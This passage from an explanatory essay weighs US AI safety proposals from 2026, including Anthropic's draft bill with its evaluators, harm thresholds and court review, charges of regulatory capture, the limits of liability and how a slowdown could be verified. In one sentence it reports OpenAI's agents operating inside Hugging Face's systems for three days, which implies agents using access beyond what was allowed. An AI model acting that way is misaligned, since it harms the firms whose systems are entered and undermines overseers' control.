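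Some members of Congress have gone further. Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a 20-year prison sentence for anyone who develops superintelligence, according to *Anthropic's proposed AI safety bill only kicks in if 50 deaths* in Tom's Hardware. That sentence would be reasonable for endangering everybody alive but absurd for making a useful product. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed that developers give the Energy Department detailed information about frontier models before deployment. According to a hostile summary in Reason, the department could nationalise the technology if it judged certain disasters likely enough. Disclosure would make sense whether or not AI threatens everybody alive, but nationalisation is hard to defend unless the disaster is extreme.

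None of these proposals had become law by early December 2026.

### Anthropic's draft bill

Anthropic had also been circulating its own bill in Congress, which Politico published in October. Under the bill, as Tom's Hardware describes it, an independent evaluator registered with the Commerce Department would periodically examine each laboratory and its models. If the evaluator found a danger of more than 50 deaths or injuries, or $1 billion of damage, from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a loss of control, it would have 72 hours to tell the department. The department would then take the evidence to a federal judge in Washington, who would decide whether to stop the model's release. No other federal agency could order a company to stop.

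According to Tech Times UK's *Anthropic's AI Bill* (2026), some critics called the draft autocratic and said it let technology companies decide how many deaths were acceptable. The objection about deaths is too broad, because it would apply to any rule limited to serious harm, which has to say how serious the harm must be. California and New York had already put the draft's figures into law.

Safety advocates thought Anthropic's leaked draft bill was too weak and compared it unfavourably with the main bill already before Congress, The Next Web reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (October 2026). Under the draft, evaluators would not need a licence, and the government would have to convince a court that a catastrophe was imminent. The draft would also override some state laws, although Anthropic said that wording was not precise enough and promised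 to rewrite it.

The word "imminent" matters most. It is a reasonable safeguard against officials who might block a useful product because of a vague fear of an ordinary disaster, but proof that a loss of control is imminent may arrive too late to help. OpenAI's agents operated inside Hugging Face's systems for three days. The evaluator would have that long just to write to the department, and a judge would see the evidence only after that. So although Anthropic has warned about existential risk, the central power in its draft is better suited to smaller disasters and might do little good if extinction were likely.

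### Regulatory capture and existing law

David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises President Trump, thinks the companies' warnings serve their own interests. The Nation reported that he accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture means that an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it and uses them against competitors. Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026) that Sacks repeated the charge against Amodei's November plan.

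The charge of regulatory capture is more plausible for the proposals than for the laws. Sinha points out that if companies need a certificate to develop models beyond a certain level of ability, those ahead when the rule starts will tend to stay ahead. An exemption from competition law would let the leaders agree on a pace that suits them. But the state laws put most of their duties on companies with more than $500 million in revenue and spare smaller rivals, which large companies trying to protect themselves would be unlikely to seek. Sinha also notes that companies don't usually capture a government that is punishing them, and that the Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic in March 2026.

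Sacks also argues that companies can slow down without anyone's permission, and that the threat of lawsuits already makes them pay for misbehaving AI. Wimbish and Dayen (2026), in *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI*, published in The American Prospect, write from the political left but also ask why Congress doesn't simply use existing laws. They warn that panic is the worst setting for making policy. They suspect that the companies want to slow down because they are spending money so fast, and they call plans by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to set up a shared standards body "cartelization".

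Existing law deals well with many of the harms that have happened so far. Hacking is already a crime, and a company whose agents damage another firm's systems can expect to be sued. The law deals less well with larger disasters, because a company can't lose more than it owns. A disaster that cost $1 trillion would ruin a developer worth $1 trillion, and one that cost $100 trillion would do it no further financial harm. The threat of a lawsuit therefore gives the developer no extra reason to prevent the larger disaster, and no lawsuit would be possible after an extinction. Sinha adds that liability takes effect only after the damage, and that nobody can insure against a catastrophe whose frequency is unknown.

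The argument also depends on the liability remaining in place. SB 3444 would have removed much of it in Illinois for the worst harms. MacCleery reports that the White House's March 2026 framework urged Congress to shield AI developers from liability. Someone who thinks lawsuits make new safety rules unnecessary should oppose both proposals.

Even people who accept the extreme risk have practical objections to a slowdown, including that nobody knows how to verify one. The nuclear test ban of 1963 left out underground tests because other countries could not detect them from a distance. Sinha argues that a limit on AI self-improvement would be hard to verify for the same reason, since a data centre training a successor model looks the same from outside as one answering users' questions.

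Sinha also complains that Amodei's September essay gives three paragraphs to restricting China's chips and one sentence to sharing information about incidents with Beijing. Sinha describes a model of a two-player race, from researchers at KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute, in which the leader may pause while the follower rushes to catch up. The follower stops when it comes to believe that a catastrophe would harm it more, not when its supply of chips falls. If the model is right, good evidence about the danger would do more to make a slowdown possible than export controls would. The model is simplified, however, and governments may not respond to evidence as its players do.

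Other critics thought Amodei had asked for too little. Lifland wants an early pause, whereas Amodei opposes a general one.

### Where the dependence on extreme risk begins

The duties whose justification depends on extreme risk are mostly those that apply before a model can reach the public. Once a company releases a model, or the model attacks somebody, harms unrelated to extinction justify rules on safety plans, incident reports, whistleblowers, audits and dangerous releases. Limits on training, a compulsory wait before AI helps to build its successor, and an international slowdown restrict companies when there may be no victims. These measures are justified mainly if something could go irreversibly wrong inside the laboratory.

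Rules on models that companies use internally fall between the two. Disclosing the models' risks to a regulator is a small burden on companies, and the events of 2026 are reason enough to require it. Restricting the models' use would be a large burden, and the case for doing so depends heavily on how likely a legislator thinks it is that people could permanently lose control of AI.
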